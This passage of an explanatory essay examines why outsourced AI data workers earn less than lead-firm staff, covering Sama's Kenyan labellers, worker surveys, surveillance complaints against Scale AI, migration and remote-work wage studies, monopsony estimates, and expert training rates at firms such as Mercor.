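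In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME on contracts that OpenAI and Sama had signed in late 2021. Workers in Kenya read and labelled passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance, or 11 to 16 percent of that rate.

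Sama said that the $12.50 also covered its infrastructure and the pay of quality analysts and team leaders, and the workers' figures are after tax, so the difference was not all profit. Still, ignoring tax, raising take-home pay by $1 an hour would have cost only about 8 percent of the contract price, so the lead firm's price was not the only thing keeping wages low.

These figures show how Sama divided the money it received, but not how much less its workers earned than equally skilled OpenAI employees, because OpenAI had no labellers of its own in Nairobi. Even if Sama had passed on the full $12.50, a Kenyan labeller would have earned less than the median respondent in the American survey.

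Sama was founded to pay poor people better. It began in 2008 as a non-profit that practised "impact sourcing", which means giving outsourced work to people who have trouble finding jobs, and it kept its social mission when it later became a for-profit company. In *The poverty of ethical AI*, Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) still reported low wages, insecure contracts and tight discipline there, after visiting three of its offices in Kenya and Uganda in spring 2023 and interviewing workers and managers. They argue that clients can move this work across the world over small differences in cost, so a contractor that pays more risks losing both business and investors. Sama made numerous changes after seeing their preliminary results, which suggests it had some room to improve conditions.

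Pidoux and colleagues, who provide more recent figures on pay, mapped 17 companies that do data work or content moderation with African workers. Ten had active operations on the continent, spread over 43 of its 55 countries. The map is more useful for showing where these companies operate than how many people they employ, because some headcounts can't be right. For example, it lists more than three million employees for Africashore.

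Their questionnaire drew 81 responses, which the African Content Moderators Union collected through its own network. Almost all the respondents were content moderators, most lived in Kenya, and 83 percent no longer had a job when they answered. Sama had employed 48 of the 68 who named a company. The results therefore mostly describe former Sama staff in touch with a union and can't represent data workers across Africa.

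Of the 58 people who answered the question about pay, 34 had earned between $251 and $500 a month. At nine hours a day and 22 days a month, that is roughly $1.27 to $2.53 an hour, in line with what TIME reported. In total, 47 earned $500 or less, below Kenya's national average of $590, although the union members who helped run the study all had degrees. Sama employed both the lowest-paid respondents and all nine who earned more than $500, which shows how much pay can vary within one intermediary.

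### Short contracts, secrecy and distressing work

Tubaro and colleagues expected outsourced workers to have worse conditions as well as lower pay. The surveys show that outsourced work is insecure and sometimes harmful, but none includes answers to the same questions from the lead firms' own staff. They can therefore only suggest how much worse conditions are for outsourced workers than for staff.

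Job security was poor in both Africa and the United States. About a quarter of the African respondents who described their contracts had one lasting less than three months, and 11 percent had no contract at all. More than a third of those who answered a question about renewals had seen their contract renewed at least three times, nearly all of them at Sama. Repeated renewal suggests that the company needed these workers for longer than it was willing to promise. Workers who will soon need another renewal also have a reason not to ask for more.

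In the American survey, the median respondent had been with their current employer for a year, and 31 percent had been suspended, usually without pay. A former Outlier worker lost access for three months after receiving a notice about breaking community guidelines. Support sent what looked like an automated reply, and the worker returned only because a manager they knew personally intervened. The worker concluded that an automated system had made a mistake.

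Some data work exposes people to violent or abusive material. Seventy percent of the American respondents had received a consent form for sensitive content, and 11 percent said they would lose their job if they refused to sign it. Sixty-two percent said their employer offered no mental health support, while 22 percent could get therapy online. In the African survey, 54 of 63 people reported high emotional stress and 47 reported a lack of psychological support. Scale AI told AFP that it warns workers about such topics in advance, lets them stop a task at any time and provides an anonymous hotline. But some raters at other companies said that people who opted out might have no other tasks to do, so a right to refuse may not help workers much unless they have other paid work.

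*Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) describes similar problems in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. The Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, wrote it for GIZ, the German government's development agency, after consulting workers, organisers, researchers and journalists. It finds that many data workers have no written terms of employment, and that non-disclosure agreements routinely prevent them from reporting harm or seeking redress. These consultations can identify problems, but they can't show what share of workers have them.

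Secrecy also makes it harder for workers to claim a share of what their work earns. Two-thirds of the African respondents reported strict confidentiality agreements, and 83 percent feared reprisals if they spoke up. An American rater said the agreement made it hard to describe the job on a CV. That could also lower pay by making it harder to find a better job. AI companies' own employees usually have to keep secrets too, but an engineer can at least tell the next employer which company they worked for.

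### Monitoring

Companies can monitor data workers even when they work at home for an intermediary. GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026), a companion study that draws on more than 35 expert interviews, reports that companies may check identity documents, watch for movement through a webcam, record keystrokes and mouse activity, and measure speed and accuracy. Software can then use these measurements to issue warnings or remove someone from a project.

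The study also explains how automated management can affect workers' claims. At one company, a worker under strain could ask a supervisor for a lighter workload. Where software supervises, workers may have nobody to ask. But the study found that people still assign tasks and lead teams at many companies, so automated management is a matter of degree.

In October 2026, monitoring of this kind led the privacy organisation noyb to file five legal complaints against Scale AI with data protection authorities in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) sets out noyb's case and puts the number of freelance workers on Outlier at more than 900,000. One of noyb's partners was DiPLab, the research group that Casilli and Tubaro founded, so the complaints and the theory discussed here come partly from the same people.

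The complaints concern third-party trackers, repeated identity checks and requests for personal data that allegedly went unanswered. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the French complaint alleges that one tracker logged cursor movements and keyboard input and sent data every few seconds. Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said it discloses its practices, asks for consent, and uses these tools to prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people correctly. No regulator had announced a decision by early November.

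Scale's published rules already confirm some close monitoring, whatever regulators decide about the trackers. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a company notice from August 2026 about a separate screen-recording tool. On projects that require it, the tool captures the worker's screen about once a minute, including any visible private messages. Workers may refuse, but then can't do paid work on that project. Automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single capture. According to the notice, Scale does not rely on consent as its legal basis for this monitoring, even though it emphasizes consent publicly.

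Lead firms monitor their own employees too. *Meta's AI Employee Tracking Tool Raises EU Privacy Concerns*, an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, describes a tool that recorded Meta employees' behavior at work in detail to train AI agents.

 

The 2026 entry mentions a backlash among employees and possible breaches of European privacy law. Meta's employees were in effect producing training data as part of their ordinary jobs, on their usual salaries. Monitoring alone therefore doesn't distinguish employees from contractors. Its consequences may differ more, since a freelancer can lose both the pay for finished work and access to the platform over something an automated system detected.

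### Annotators on xAI's payroll

The most useful comparison would involve a lead firm that employs its own annotators. Elon Musk's company xAI did this on a large scale, hiring "AI tutors" to label data and to write and grade answers for its chatbot, Grok. Its 2025 job advertisements offered $35 to $65 an hour in the United States, with medical benefits for some full-time roles.

The bottom of that range was more than twice the median wage in the American survey and higher than the $28 to $32 that GlobalLogic paid the super raters on its own payroll. The equal-skill reading predicts this if a rich AI company shares some of its rents with annotators as well as engineers.

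But these are advertised rates, and xAI may have had higher hiring standards. Many of its tutors worked in specialist fields or in several languages, so comparing their pay with a Telus rater's would again mix the effect of skill with that of the employer's position. xAI was also trying to catch up with its rivals and may have paid more to recruit quickly.

A better test would compare xAI's tutors with similarly qualified workers outside the company who did similar work for xAI in the same country. Such workers probably exist, because noyb lists xAI among Scale AI's customers. Neither company publishes the records needed for this comparison.

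Being on the payroll gave the tutors less protection in other respects. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had told them to install time-tracking software, much as an intermediary might. That September, it reported that xAI had dismissed at least 500 people from a data annotation team of about 1,500. They learned by email and lost access to the company's systems the same day. xAI promised to pay them until their contracts ended or until 30 November, which was more than the suspended workers in the American survey usually got.

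xAI employed the tutors directly, but it could evidently replace or dismiss many of them as easily as a client drops a contractor. This is consistent with relational inequality theory, in which companies also divide their own staff into categories with unequal claims on company resources. However, it makes direct employment by the lead firm a less reliable guide to a worker's standing. xAI dismissed mainly generalists and said at the time that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold.

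## How much of the gap comes from where workers live and how few buyers they have?

A labeller at a contractor in Nairobi and an engineer at a lead firm in California live in different countries, do different jobs and have different employers. Lead firms seldom hire labellers in Nairobi themselves, so AI data work offers few cases in which only one of these things differs. Researchers have found such cases in other kinds of work.

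Tubaro and colleagues expected workers outside the lead firm to fare worse where the work went abroad. But a Kenyan labeller might earn little simply because most jobs in Kenya pay little, in which case an office run by the lead firm in Nairobi might pay her badly too. Monopsony could also explain low pay, since a labeller with few buyers for her work can't easily leave, whoever employs her.

### The same worker in two countries

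*Bounding the Price Equivalent of Migration Barriers* (Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett, 2016) compares wages from around 2000 for immigrants in the United States and people who stayed in the 42 developing countries the immigrants came from. The main comparison is between men aged 35 to 39 with 9 to 12 years of schooling, all of it in their home country. Adjusted for price differences, the immigrants' wages were on average 6.84 times those of the men at home.

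Some of that could reflect ability, since people who emigrate may be more driven than people who stay. Clemens and colleagues therefore recalculated the ratio, assuming that migrants differed from non-migrants as much in unrecorded traits as in recorded ones such as schooling. The average fell only to 5.65, which they treat as a lower bound. By country, the lower bound ranged from 1.7 for Morocco to 16.4 for Yemen.

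These ratios compare what the wages can buy. A lead firm pays in dollars, and at market exchange rates the average ratio was 18.9 before adjusting for unrecorded ability. Either way, location affects pay far more than outsourcing does, which economists have found lowers pay by roughly 6 to 15 percent within countries.

*The Effect of International Migration on Productivity* (Clemens, 2012) studied a case closer to outsourced work, a single Indian software contractor. In April 2007, the US government received 123,480 applications in two days for a limited number of skilled-worker visas and chose by lottery which to process. It held a similar lottery in 2008. Programmers who won could work in the United States, while those who lost stayed in India with the same employer. Because the selection was random, the two groups should have been equally able. Location alone accounted for about three-quarters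 of the pay gap between the two countries.

The programmers in India and the United States all worked for a contractor with American clients, so they were all outside the lead firm. Clemens thinks those in the United States earned more because they were more productive there. Clients paid the contractor about $75,000 a year more for a programmer in the United States, although they could have had the same software written in India. A relational theorist might add that programmers who work beside the client's staff can compare their own pay with the staff's.

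Neither reason applies easily to labelling. A labelled image is worth the same to the client wherever the labeller lives, and a remote labeller may never meet the client's staff. If a Kenyan earns less than an equally skilled Californian for the same label, the more likely reason is that the Kenyan will accept lower pay.

### Remote pay and local wages

*The International Price of Remote Work* (Brinatti, Cravino and colleagues, 2023) examines pay on a large online platform where clients hire people for jobs such as design, programming and translation. It uses the profiles of about 100,000 workers in 183 countries. None of them was on the client's payroll, so working outside the client firm can't explain why some earned more than others.

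On average, Indian workers earned a third of what American workers did. After Brinatti and colleagues adjusted for occupation, experience, test scores and clients' ratings, the worker's country still accounted for 31 percent of the variation in pay, more than all the other factors together. The client's country accounted for 0.04 percent.

Pay rose with GDP per person in the worker's country, with an elasticity of 0.22, so 10 percent higher GDP per person went with about 2.2 percent higher pay. At that elasticity, workers in a country with a sixteenth of American GDP per person would earn (1/16)^0.22, or about 54 percent, of the American level. Among people who worked for the same client, the elasticity was 0.15, which implies about 66 percent.

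Americans might also be better at the work in ways that tests and ratings miss. Exchange rates provide a check on this, because a sudden fall in the Philippine peso lowers the dollar value of what a Filipino designer could earn locally but doesn't change her skill. When a currency lost 10 percent against the dollar, remote workers' dollar pay fell by about 2 percent. This is close to the pattern across countries, so local wages probably explain much of that pattern.

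The result fits the bargaining formula, in which pay depends partly on the worker's outside option. It is also weak evidence that these outsiders got little of their clients' rents. Clients in richer countries paid only slightly more, but a client's country is a poor guide to its profits.

Location mattered less on the platform than in ordinary jobs, because workers there compete across borders. When competitors' pay changed by 10 percent, a worker's own pay changed by about 7.4 percent. Pay would converge further if clients regarded workers from different countries as interchangeable, but in data work they may not, partly because of language. *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) reports that voice recordings in the Spanish of Spain can pay more than three times as much as recordings in Latin American Spanish, because clients prefer the Spanish of Spain. In this case, location affects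 what clients will pay as well as what workers will accept.

The platform's typical worker asked for $18 an hour, far more than most data workers abroad earn. Local wages could have a stronger effect in simple labelling, where clients can replace workers more easily.

### Staff in a multinational's foreign offices

*Across-Country Wage Compression in Multinationals* (Hjort, Li and Sarsons, 2025) found that many multinationals pay their own staff in poorer countries much more than the local wage. This suggests that location does not explain the whole gap, because if it did, lead firms would pay those staff roughly the local wage. The study used a consulting company's records on 1,215 employers from 2000 to 2015. Most were private firms, but some were aid organisations or other public bodies. The company had sorted jobs into 309 standard titles, including cleaner, guard and data entry clerk,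 so the researchers could compare pay for the same job at headquarters and abroad.

That comparison was possible within a single year for only 80 employers. At these employers, locally hired staff abroad earned an average of 89 percent of headquarters pay for the same job. The figure was 78 percent in countries poorer than the headquarters country, though many of those aren't very poor.

A firm might pay well everywhere because its methods make all its workers productive. Hjort and colleagues therefore looked at pay in firms' foreign offices when the minimum wage rose in the headquarters' country or US state. A higher minimum wage in Washington State, for example, doesn't change what other employers in Nairobi offer a guard. But pay for low-skilled staff in the affected firms' foreign offices rose about 6.5 percent relative to pay for people in the same job and city whose employers had no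 minimum wage increase at headquarters.

That figure comes from minimum wage increases that were at least two years apart from any other. Across all increases, pay abroad rose by only 0.7 percent on average. A 1 percent raise at headquarters led to an estimated raise of about 0.2 percent abroad, although this estimate is imprecise. Brazilian records that follow individual workers also showed a clear rise. The number of staff in Brazil hardly changed, so it is unlikely that pay rose because firms had moved more work there.

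These workers' pay rose because colleagues in another country had received a raise, while their outside options stayed the same. This suggests that being an insider matters across borders, as relational inequality theory would predict. The reason could be fairness, but Hjort and colleagues also suggest that a single pay system may be cheaper to run, or that some firms are making a mistake.

The evidence is less clear on which insiders benefit most. In their data, the link to headquarters pay was strongest in low-skilled jobs. *Global Managers, Local Workers* (Minni, 2024) found the opposite at one multinational with about 124,000 employees. Managers' pay followed headquarters pay more than twice as closely as did factory workers' pay, which depended more on local wages. Even so, in the typical country the company paid its factory workers about three times the average local wage, though some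 of that premium may reflect better-qualified staff.

Working outside the lead firm could therefore lower pay much more in a poor country than in Germany or Italy. A multinational's own employee in a poorer country may earn about a fifth less than at headquarters, while a contractor's employee there may earn close to the local wage. But if a lead firm's pay rules would give labellers the higher rate, it has a strong reason to use a contractor instead.

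### When a pay cut loses few workers

An employer can have monopsony power even when it has many competitors, if few of its workers would leave over lower pay. Economists measure this with the elasticity of labour supply to one employer, which is the percentage change in the number of people willing to work there divided by the percentage change in pay.

Suppose an hour of labelling is worth $20 to a client who pays 100 people $10 an hour each. The client's profit is $1,000 an hour. If the elasticity of labour supply is 0.1, a 10 percent pay cut loses about one worker, and profit rises to 99 × $11 = $1,089. If the elasticity is 4, the same cut loses about 34 workers, and profit falls to 66 × $11 = $726.

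A client who has to offer everyone the same rate makes the most profit by setting it at:

*pay = value of the work × elasticity ÷ (1 + elasticity)*

With an elasticity of 4, pay is $20 × 4 ÷ 5 = $16 an hour. With an elasticity of 0.1, it is $20 × 0.1 ÷ 1.1 = $1.82. The difference between the work's value and the lower pay is called the markdown.

Dube, Jacobs and colleagues estimated the elasticity on Amazon Mechanical Turk in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2018). They reanalysed five experiments from the 2010s in which researchers had randomly varied pay. In three of these, the researchers first posted a simple task and asked people whether they wanted to hear about future work. They then divided those who said yes into groups and offered each group the next task at a different rate of pay.

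In one of these experiments, people were offered 3, 4 or 5 cents to judge whether a product review was positive. Of the 600 people offered 3 cents, 357 accepted, compared with 371 of the 600 offered 5 cents. In another, the task was to think of uses for a brick, and 68 of the 131 people offered nothing agreed to do it anyway. In the other two, people who had finished a task could do more of the same for a randomly chosen bonus.

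The average elasticity across the experiments was 0.14. Dube and colleagues also analysed more than 600,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017 to see whether better-paid batches filled faster, and estimated an elasticity of about 0.08. Their more detailed version of the formula, which separates attracting workers from keeping them, implies that workers got less than 20 percent of the value of their work if clients used their power fully.

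The experiments measured how workers responded to pay, but not what their work was worth to clients. They also tested whether people would accept one small task, and in three cases those people had just asked for more work. Someone may accept a 3-cent task today but leave the platform within a few months if the pay stays that low. The elasticity over a year is therefore probably higher, which would make the markdown smaller.

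Mechanical Turk had many clients, so a shortage of buyers doesn't explain the low elasticity. Dube and colleagues think workers differ in which tasks they like and have trouble telling which ones pay well for the time they take. In *Market Power and Artificial Intelligence Work on Online Labour Markets*, Duch Brown, Gomez-Herrera and colleagues (2022) found that workers on one online platform became less responsive to pay after the platform changed a policy. They also found that AI projects there paid about 3 percent more than other projects, with higher demand and fewer available workers. Workers outside the client firm can therefore gain a little from scarcity without a recognised claim on the client, although this result covers AI work in general and may not apply to labelling.

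A platform can also limit how many buyers a worker has by imposing a quota like the one Venezuelans faced. Such a quota can be a source of monopsony as well as a form of social closure.

Monopsony can explain the gap between insiders and outsiders only if it is weaker inside the lead firm. That is plausible for AI engineers, since several rich companies want to hire them. But direct employment doesn't always protect workers from monopsony. Dube and colleagues point out that earlier estimates for nurses imply similar markdowns, although nurses are skilled and hospitals usually employ them directly.

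### Does the lead firm's power make pay low abroad?

Buyers can also have power over contractors. Critical scholars of global value chains see this power as a major reason for low pay in poorer countries. The economists William Milberg and Deborah Winkler argue in *Outsourcing Economics* (2013) that lead firms limit competition in their own markets while encouraging it among their suppliers, so they can keep much of the saving from cheaper inputs as profit. The political economist Benjamin Selwyn goes further and calls these arrangements poverty chains, because many workers who produce for lead firms remain poor.

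In *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy*, Ahmad (2026) applies this view to AI. In 2020, Cognizant, a large technology services company, stopped moderating content for Meta, partly because of bad publicity. According to Ahmad, it also stopped because Meta controlled the software and the workers so closely that Cognizant could not move into more valuable work. In Hyderabad, India, Cognizant transferred most of its workforce to another large contractor. Ahmad argues that such transfers rarely improve conditions, because the new employer usually inherits the same surveillance and low pay.

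Ahmad's case suggests that even a large contractor may have little bargaining power with a lead firm, but Ahmad gives no wage figures. Wilmers found that American suppliers paid lower wages as they came to depend on large buyers, which is better evidence about pay.

However, pay is low across poor countries, including in jobs unconnected to foreign lead firms. Clemens and colleagues measured wage gaps for workers in general. An AI company may benefit from the low wages a Kenyan labeller could earn elsewhere, but it didn't cause them. Defenders of the value-chain view could argue that unequal trade helps keep whole countries poor, but that would harm a country's insiders and outsiders alike, so it wouldn't explain why outsiders earn less.

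Low local wages help explain why people accept data work. Raymond and colleagues found that platform workers in Egypt earned slightly more per hour than the national average. Some people may prefer data work to a local job because they can do it from home or earn dollars, but there is little good evidence on how many do. Mushro surveyed 30 Latin American annotators, who gave financial independence as their main reason for doing the work, yet half said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. The sample is small, and Mushro has ties to Sapien AI, an annotation company.

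Accepting a job shows that it is better than the available alternatives, but not that the buyer couldn't pay more. Local wages may explain why people in Nairobi worked for Sama for less than $2 an hour, but they don't determine who should get the rest of the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid.

### Dividing one pay gap

The earlier example of an invented labeller can illustrate how much of a gap each account could explain. Her work is worth $45 an hour to the lead firm, and her share of the surplus is fixed at 30 percent. She could earn $15 elsewhere in California or $3 elsewhere in Kenya. A contractor that gets the Californian price has $18 left per hour of her work after its other costs, so in Kenya it would pay her $3 plus 30 percent of the remaining $15, or $7.50. If contractors bid the price down until there is no surplus, she earns only what she could get elsewhere.

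| Where she lives | Lead firm employs her | Contractor gets the Californian price | Contractors bid the price down |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $24.00 | $15.90 | $15.00 |
| Kenya | $15.60 | $7.50 | $3.00 |

An insider in California earns $21 an hour more than an outsider in Kenya whose employer has bid its price down. Location accounts for $8.40 of the gap, the amount the insider's pay would fall if she moved to Kenya. Moving her job to a contractor there would lower her pay by another $8.10, and competition among contractors would lower it by the remaining $4.50. The value-chain account can explain that last part to the extent that the lead firm encourages the competition. Muldoon and colleagues found that clients can move data work between countries over small differences in cost, which suggests that lead firms do encourage it.

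The amount she loses at each step depends on which comes first. If her job first goes to a low-bidding contractor in California, leaving the lead firm costs her $9, and moving to Kenya then costs $12. If the job moves to Kenya first, leaving the lead firm for such a contractor costs her $12.60. The penalty is larger there because the low local wage creates more surplus, which only the lead firm's own employees share.

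Part of the apparent effect of living in Kenya may come from monopsony, because few buyers compete for workers there. If another client in Nairobi offered labellers $6 an hour, the most a labeller could earn elsewhere would double, and a contractor would have to pay at least $6 to keep her.

None of these figures includes the difference in pay between a labeller and an engineer, which could be larger than all of them together.

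## Are highly skilled workers outside the firm also paid less?

The outsourcing pay penalty is best documented for cleaners, guards and canteen staff, whom a lead firm can replace fairly easily. If it applies regardless of skill, programmers and engineers should lose pay too. Economists have studied them much less, partly because payroll records make it hard to tell whether their jobs were outsourced. A programmer who leaves a bank for a consulting firm may still be doing the bank's work, or she may have found a better job unrelated to the bank.

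Gürer and Taymaz (2025), in *Skill-biased Wage Effects of Domestic Outsourcing*, used Turkish records that show which companies buy from which. Like the German study of canteen workers, they first looked for groups of workers who moved together to a contractor. They then kept only the groups whose old employer had bought nothing from the contractor in the three months before the move and bought something within nine months after it. Fewer than one in ten of the workers were in groups that met both conditions. About seven in ten had moved between companies that did no recorded business with each other in either period.

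Pay did not clearly change for people who moved to cleaning, security, catering or logistics firms that did no business with their old employer. Researchers without data on trade between companies may therefore count some ordinary job changes as outsourcing and underestimate the pay penalty.

Gürer and Taymaz matched the workers who passed the test with people of similar age and earlier pay, in the same industry, whose jobs had not moved. The 1,621 who went to cleaning, security, catering and logistics contractors lost 3 to 4 percent of their daily pay at once and about 10 percent by the end of the third year. The 903 who went to contractors in programming, engineering, consulting and similar services gained about 10 percent over the same three years. The pattern was the same among people who stayed with one contractor, so the gain did not come from specialists soon leaving for better offers.

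### Why a contractor might pay a specialist more

Gürer and Taymaz suggest that the skilled workers took valuable knowledge with them. A contractor may have won a factory's business because it employs an engineer who knows the factory's systems, and it would struggle to replace her. They also think specialised firms use skilled people more efficiently, because one team can serve several clients. A cleaner usually cleans the same floors as before, so the contractor gains little by employing her.

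Under the bargaining formula, leaving the lead firm can raise a worker's pay as well as lower it. The invented radiologist earned $109 an hour at the lead firm and could earn $100 elsewhere. Suppose a contractor sends her scans from several hospitals, so that she never waits for work and each hour of her time is worth $160. With the same 30 percent share of the surplus, she earns $100 + 0.3 × $60 = $118, or 8 percent more than before, because the contractor makes more from her work than the lead firm did.

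Pay comparisons among colleagues may also lead firms to pay highly skilled outsiders more. These comparisons tend to raise a janitor's wage, but they can hold down the wages of a firm's scarcest specialists, since a manager who gives one engineer a large raise has to face the others. Hiring a contractor avoids that problem. Houseman, Kalleberg and Erickcek (2003), in *The Role of Temporary Agency Employment in Tight Labor Markets*, found that American hospitals paid more for agency nurses than for their own, partly because this let them fill vacancies without raising every nurse's pay. As in Weil's account of outsourcing, the hospitals used outside workers to avoid paying everyone the same, but here the outsiders got the higher rate.

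Kunda, Barley and Evans (2002) found something similar in *Why Do Contractors Contract?*, based on interviews with contract software developers, engineers and technical writers in the United States. Many believed they earned more than the permanent staff beside them. They also described worrying about finding the next contract and feeling that they didn't belong where they worked. Most had chosen contracting, and they were describing their own pay, so the interviews can't give a reliable figure for the difference in pay.

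### How far to trust the skilled workers' gain

The Turkish records contain no occupations or qualifications, so Gürer and Taymaz call a worker highly skilled if the contractor is in a professional industry, whatever the worker's own job. About a quarter of these workers had been earning no more than 1.25 times the minimum wage. The matching also ignored occupation, so a programmer might have been compared with a production supervisor who earned the same. If programmers' pay was rising faster than supervisors', some of the gain would have come without outsourcing.

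Still, this problem would have to be very large to change the main conclusion. Skilled workers would have lost as much as the cleaners and guards did only if their pay had been on course to rise about 20 percent more than their counterparts' over three years.

A more serious gap is that the study includes only people with recorded wages in all 16 quarters around the move, so it leaves out anyone who lost their job for a few months. Italian records fill this gap because employers there must tell the social security authority why each job ended, and one recognised reason is the transfer of part of the business to another company.

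In *The Consequences of Domestic Outsourcing on Workers* (2024), Daruich, Kuntze and colleagues used this entry to identify outsourced workers in many occupations, including the roughly one quarter who never worked for the contractor in the year of the transfer. A year later, outsourced workers' earnings were about 23 percent below those of similar people whose jobs had not moved, and after five years they were still about 10 percent below. Most of the loss came from unemployment or other time out of work. Many contractors were new companies, and 13 percent closed in the year after the transfer, compared with the usual 3 percent for Italian firms.

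Skill made a large difference to workers' earnings after outsourcing. Cooks lost about 40 percent of their earnings in the first year and were still 20 percent down after five years. Software developers lost almost nothing at first and were about 15 percent ahead after five years, although this estimate is imprecise. People whom consulting companies had outsourced ended up about 17 percent ahead. In general, workers whose jobs consisted mainly of analysis or dealing with people lost only about a third as much as manual workers in the first year, and they had recovered by the fifth.

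Daruich and colleagues also compared workers by their previous earnings. The best-paid quarter lost about 20 percent in the first year, against 35 percent for the worst-paid quarter. Since high pay is a rough sign of skill, outsourcing seems to have hurt skilled Italian workers at first, even if most of them later recovered.

One Italian result does not fit well with the idea that outsourced workers lose rents. First-year losses were over 30 percent among people who had left the least productive companies, which presumably had little rent to share, and about 11 percent among people who had left the most productive. Daruich and colleagues think many Italian employers outsource when revenue falls, to get around strict dismissal laws. If so, the Italian figures mostly measure who finds work again after losing a job, and are weaker evidence on whether a programmer earns more inside a lead firm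 or outside it.

French evidence is closer to that question but weaker in design. Bergeaud, Mazet-Sonilhac and colleagues (2021), in *Technological Change and Domestic Outsourcing*, studied how the arrival of broadband led companies to outsource more services. They followed people who moved from an ordinary company to a contractor. The hourly pay of cleaners, guards, drivers and logistics workers fell by 4 percent after the move and was still 2 percent lower five years later. IT specialists and consultants eventually gained about 4 percent. They earned around €30 an hour at contractors, compared with €28 in manufacturing and €25 in other services.

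The French researchers counted every such move as outsourcing, without checking whether the old employer became a client. They call the wage results suggestive and note that skilled people may have moved by choice. In the version published in 2025, Bergeaud and colleagues still concluded that skilled workers gained and unskilled workers lost. Gürer and Taymaz also cite American survey research by Spitze (2022), which found that the gain for skilled workers was too small to distinguish from zero.

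People who choose to move usually do so for better pay, so the French estimate of the gain is probably too high, and the Turkish one may be too. It is safer to conclude that outsourcing lowers skilled workers' pay much less than other workers' pay, and often not at all, than to conclude that it raises their pay.

Wages also leave out part of what employees receive. Goos, Salomons and colleagues (2025), in *Domestic Outsourcing and Worker Outcomes*, studied workers whose companies had moved them to a staffing firm's payroll but who kept doing the same job. Their hourly wages grew more slowly than those of similar workers, fewer of them had permanent contracts, and their pension contributions fell sharply. A consultant whose wage rises by 4 percent could still be worse off if her new employer pays less into her pension, and neither the Turkish nor the French study would show this.

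### Lawyers and doctors who train AI models

A computer can check whether a piece of software runs, so an AI model can learn a lot of programming by trial and error. Checking a legal memo or a diagnosis is harder, so AI companies pay lawyers and doctors to write a rubric, a detailed checklist of what a good answer must contain, and use it to score the model's attempts. Dzieza (2026), in a feature for The Verge, also describes professionals who write ideal answers, look for questions that a model gets wrong, or spend days producing the documents of an imaginary company for a model to work with. This work is a much better test of whether skill protects workers outside the firm from lower pay than the captcha solving done by Venezuelan engineers, because here the client is paying for the workers' professional skills.

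The best-known intermediary is Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that around 30,000 people train models through it, often for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They include lawyers, doctors, financial consultants and cooks, and are usually contractors paid by the hour. One worker said they would never earn as much again.

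Mercor's website listed an average rate of $86 an hour in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), which found listings from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer PhD-level questions that took about two hours each, The Information reports in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. By October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for physicists and $120 for software engineers, according to *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026).

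These are far above the median of $15 in the 2025 survey of American data workers. They can't all be typical, however. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects the rates that platforms advertise and works out a median for each platform in each field. Its figures for 4 December 2026 show how much depends on the intermediary:

| Field | Lowest platform median, per hour | Highest platform median, per hour |
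|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |

Some of this spread comes from hiring in different countries, but even among vacancies open to people in the United States, the median for law, medicine and finance combined ranged from $24 on one platform to $300 on another. If competition set a single price for a lawyer's skill, pay should differ less between platforms. But "law" is a broad label, and one platform may want people to check simple contracts while another wants experienced litigators. The figures are consistent with the idea that a specialist earns more at a strong intermediary, but they aren't good evidence for it.

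General labellers earn much less. A vacancy on the same site, *Data Annotator at micro1*, offered $6 to $10 an hour to people in most countries. Yang (2026) reports a wider gap in *An AI job boom*, which draws on interviews with ten workers in China and Australia. People with doctorates or similar qualifications could earn A$400 to A$800 an hour for specialised tasks if they lived in a rich country, while general labellers often earned A$6 a day or less. Over an eight-hour day, A$6 is 75 cents an hour, so the lowest specialist rate was more than 500 times as high. Location accounts for part of that difference, and Yang says the specialised tasks were rare and hard to get.

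The Guardian, quoted in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), placed people like Google's raters in a middle layer, paid more than annotators in Nairobi or Bogotá but far less than the engineers who design the models.

### Whether rates are rising

The highest advertised rates are for different jobs, so they don't show a trend. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of a Bloomberg report from November 2025, mentions up to $1,000 an hour at Surge AI for start-up chief executives and venture capital partners. A year later, recruiters offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. Total spending grew for a time. Mercor was paying its experts over $1.5 million a day in the November report and about $2 million a day in January.

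Pay for the same work seems to have fallen. Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers, and nearly all of those with experience of Mercor said pay dropped and demands grew as a project went on. One woman moved from one Mercor project to an almost identical one that had harder tasks and the same time limit but paid $8 less an hour.

The clearest case involved about 5,000 people who were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. In November 2025, Mercor ended the project early and invited them to another one, which turned out to be the same job at $16 an hour, 24 percent less. Thousands still joined the new project, where they had no team leaders to ask and could no longer send one another direct messages.

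Tagging videos takes little expertise, but some of the people doing it were highly skilled. One was an illustrator in her fifties who had lost 85 percent of her usual work in a year and blamed AI. Skill protects outside workers mainly by giving them other ways to earn money, and in her profession that protection was disappearing. *Humans in the machine*, published by Bianet (2026), lists underemployed writers, laid-off professionals and recent graduates with advanced degrees among the people who take this work, along with people who do it on top of a full-time job. An unemployed screenwriter, however talented, often can't turn down a poor rate the way a doctor with a hospital post can.

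### From an hourly rate to a yearly income

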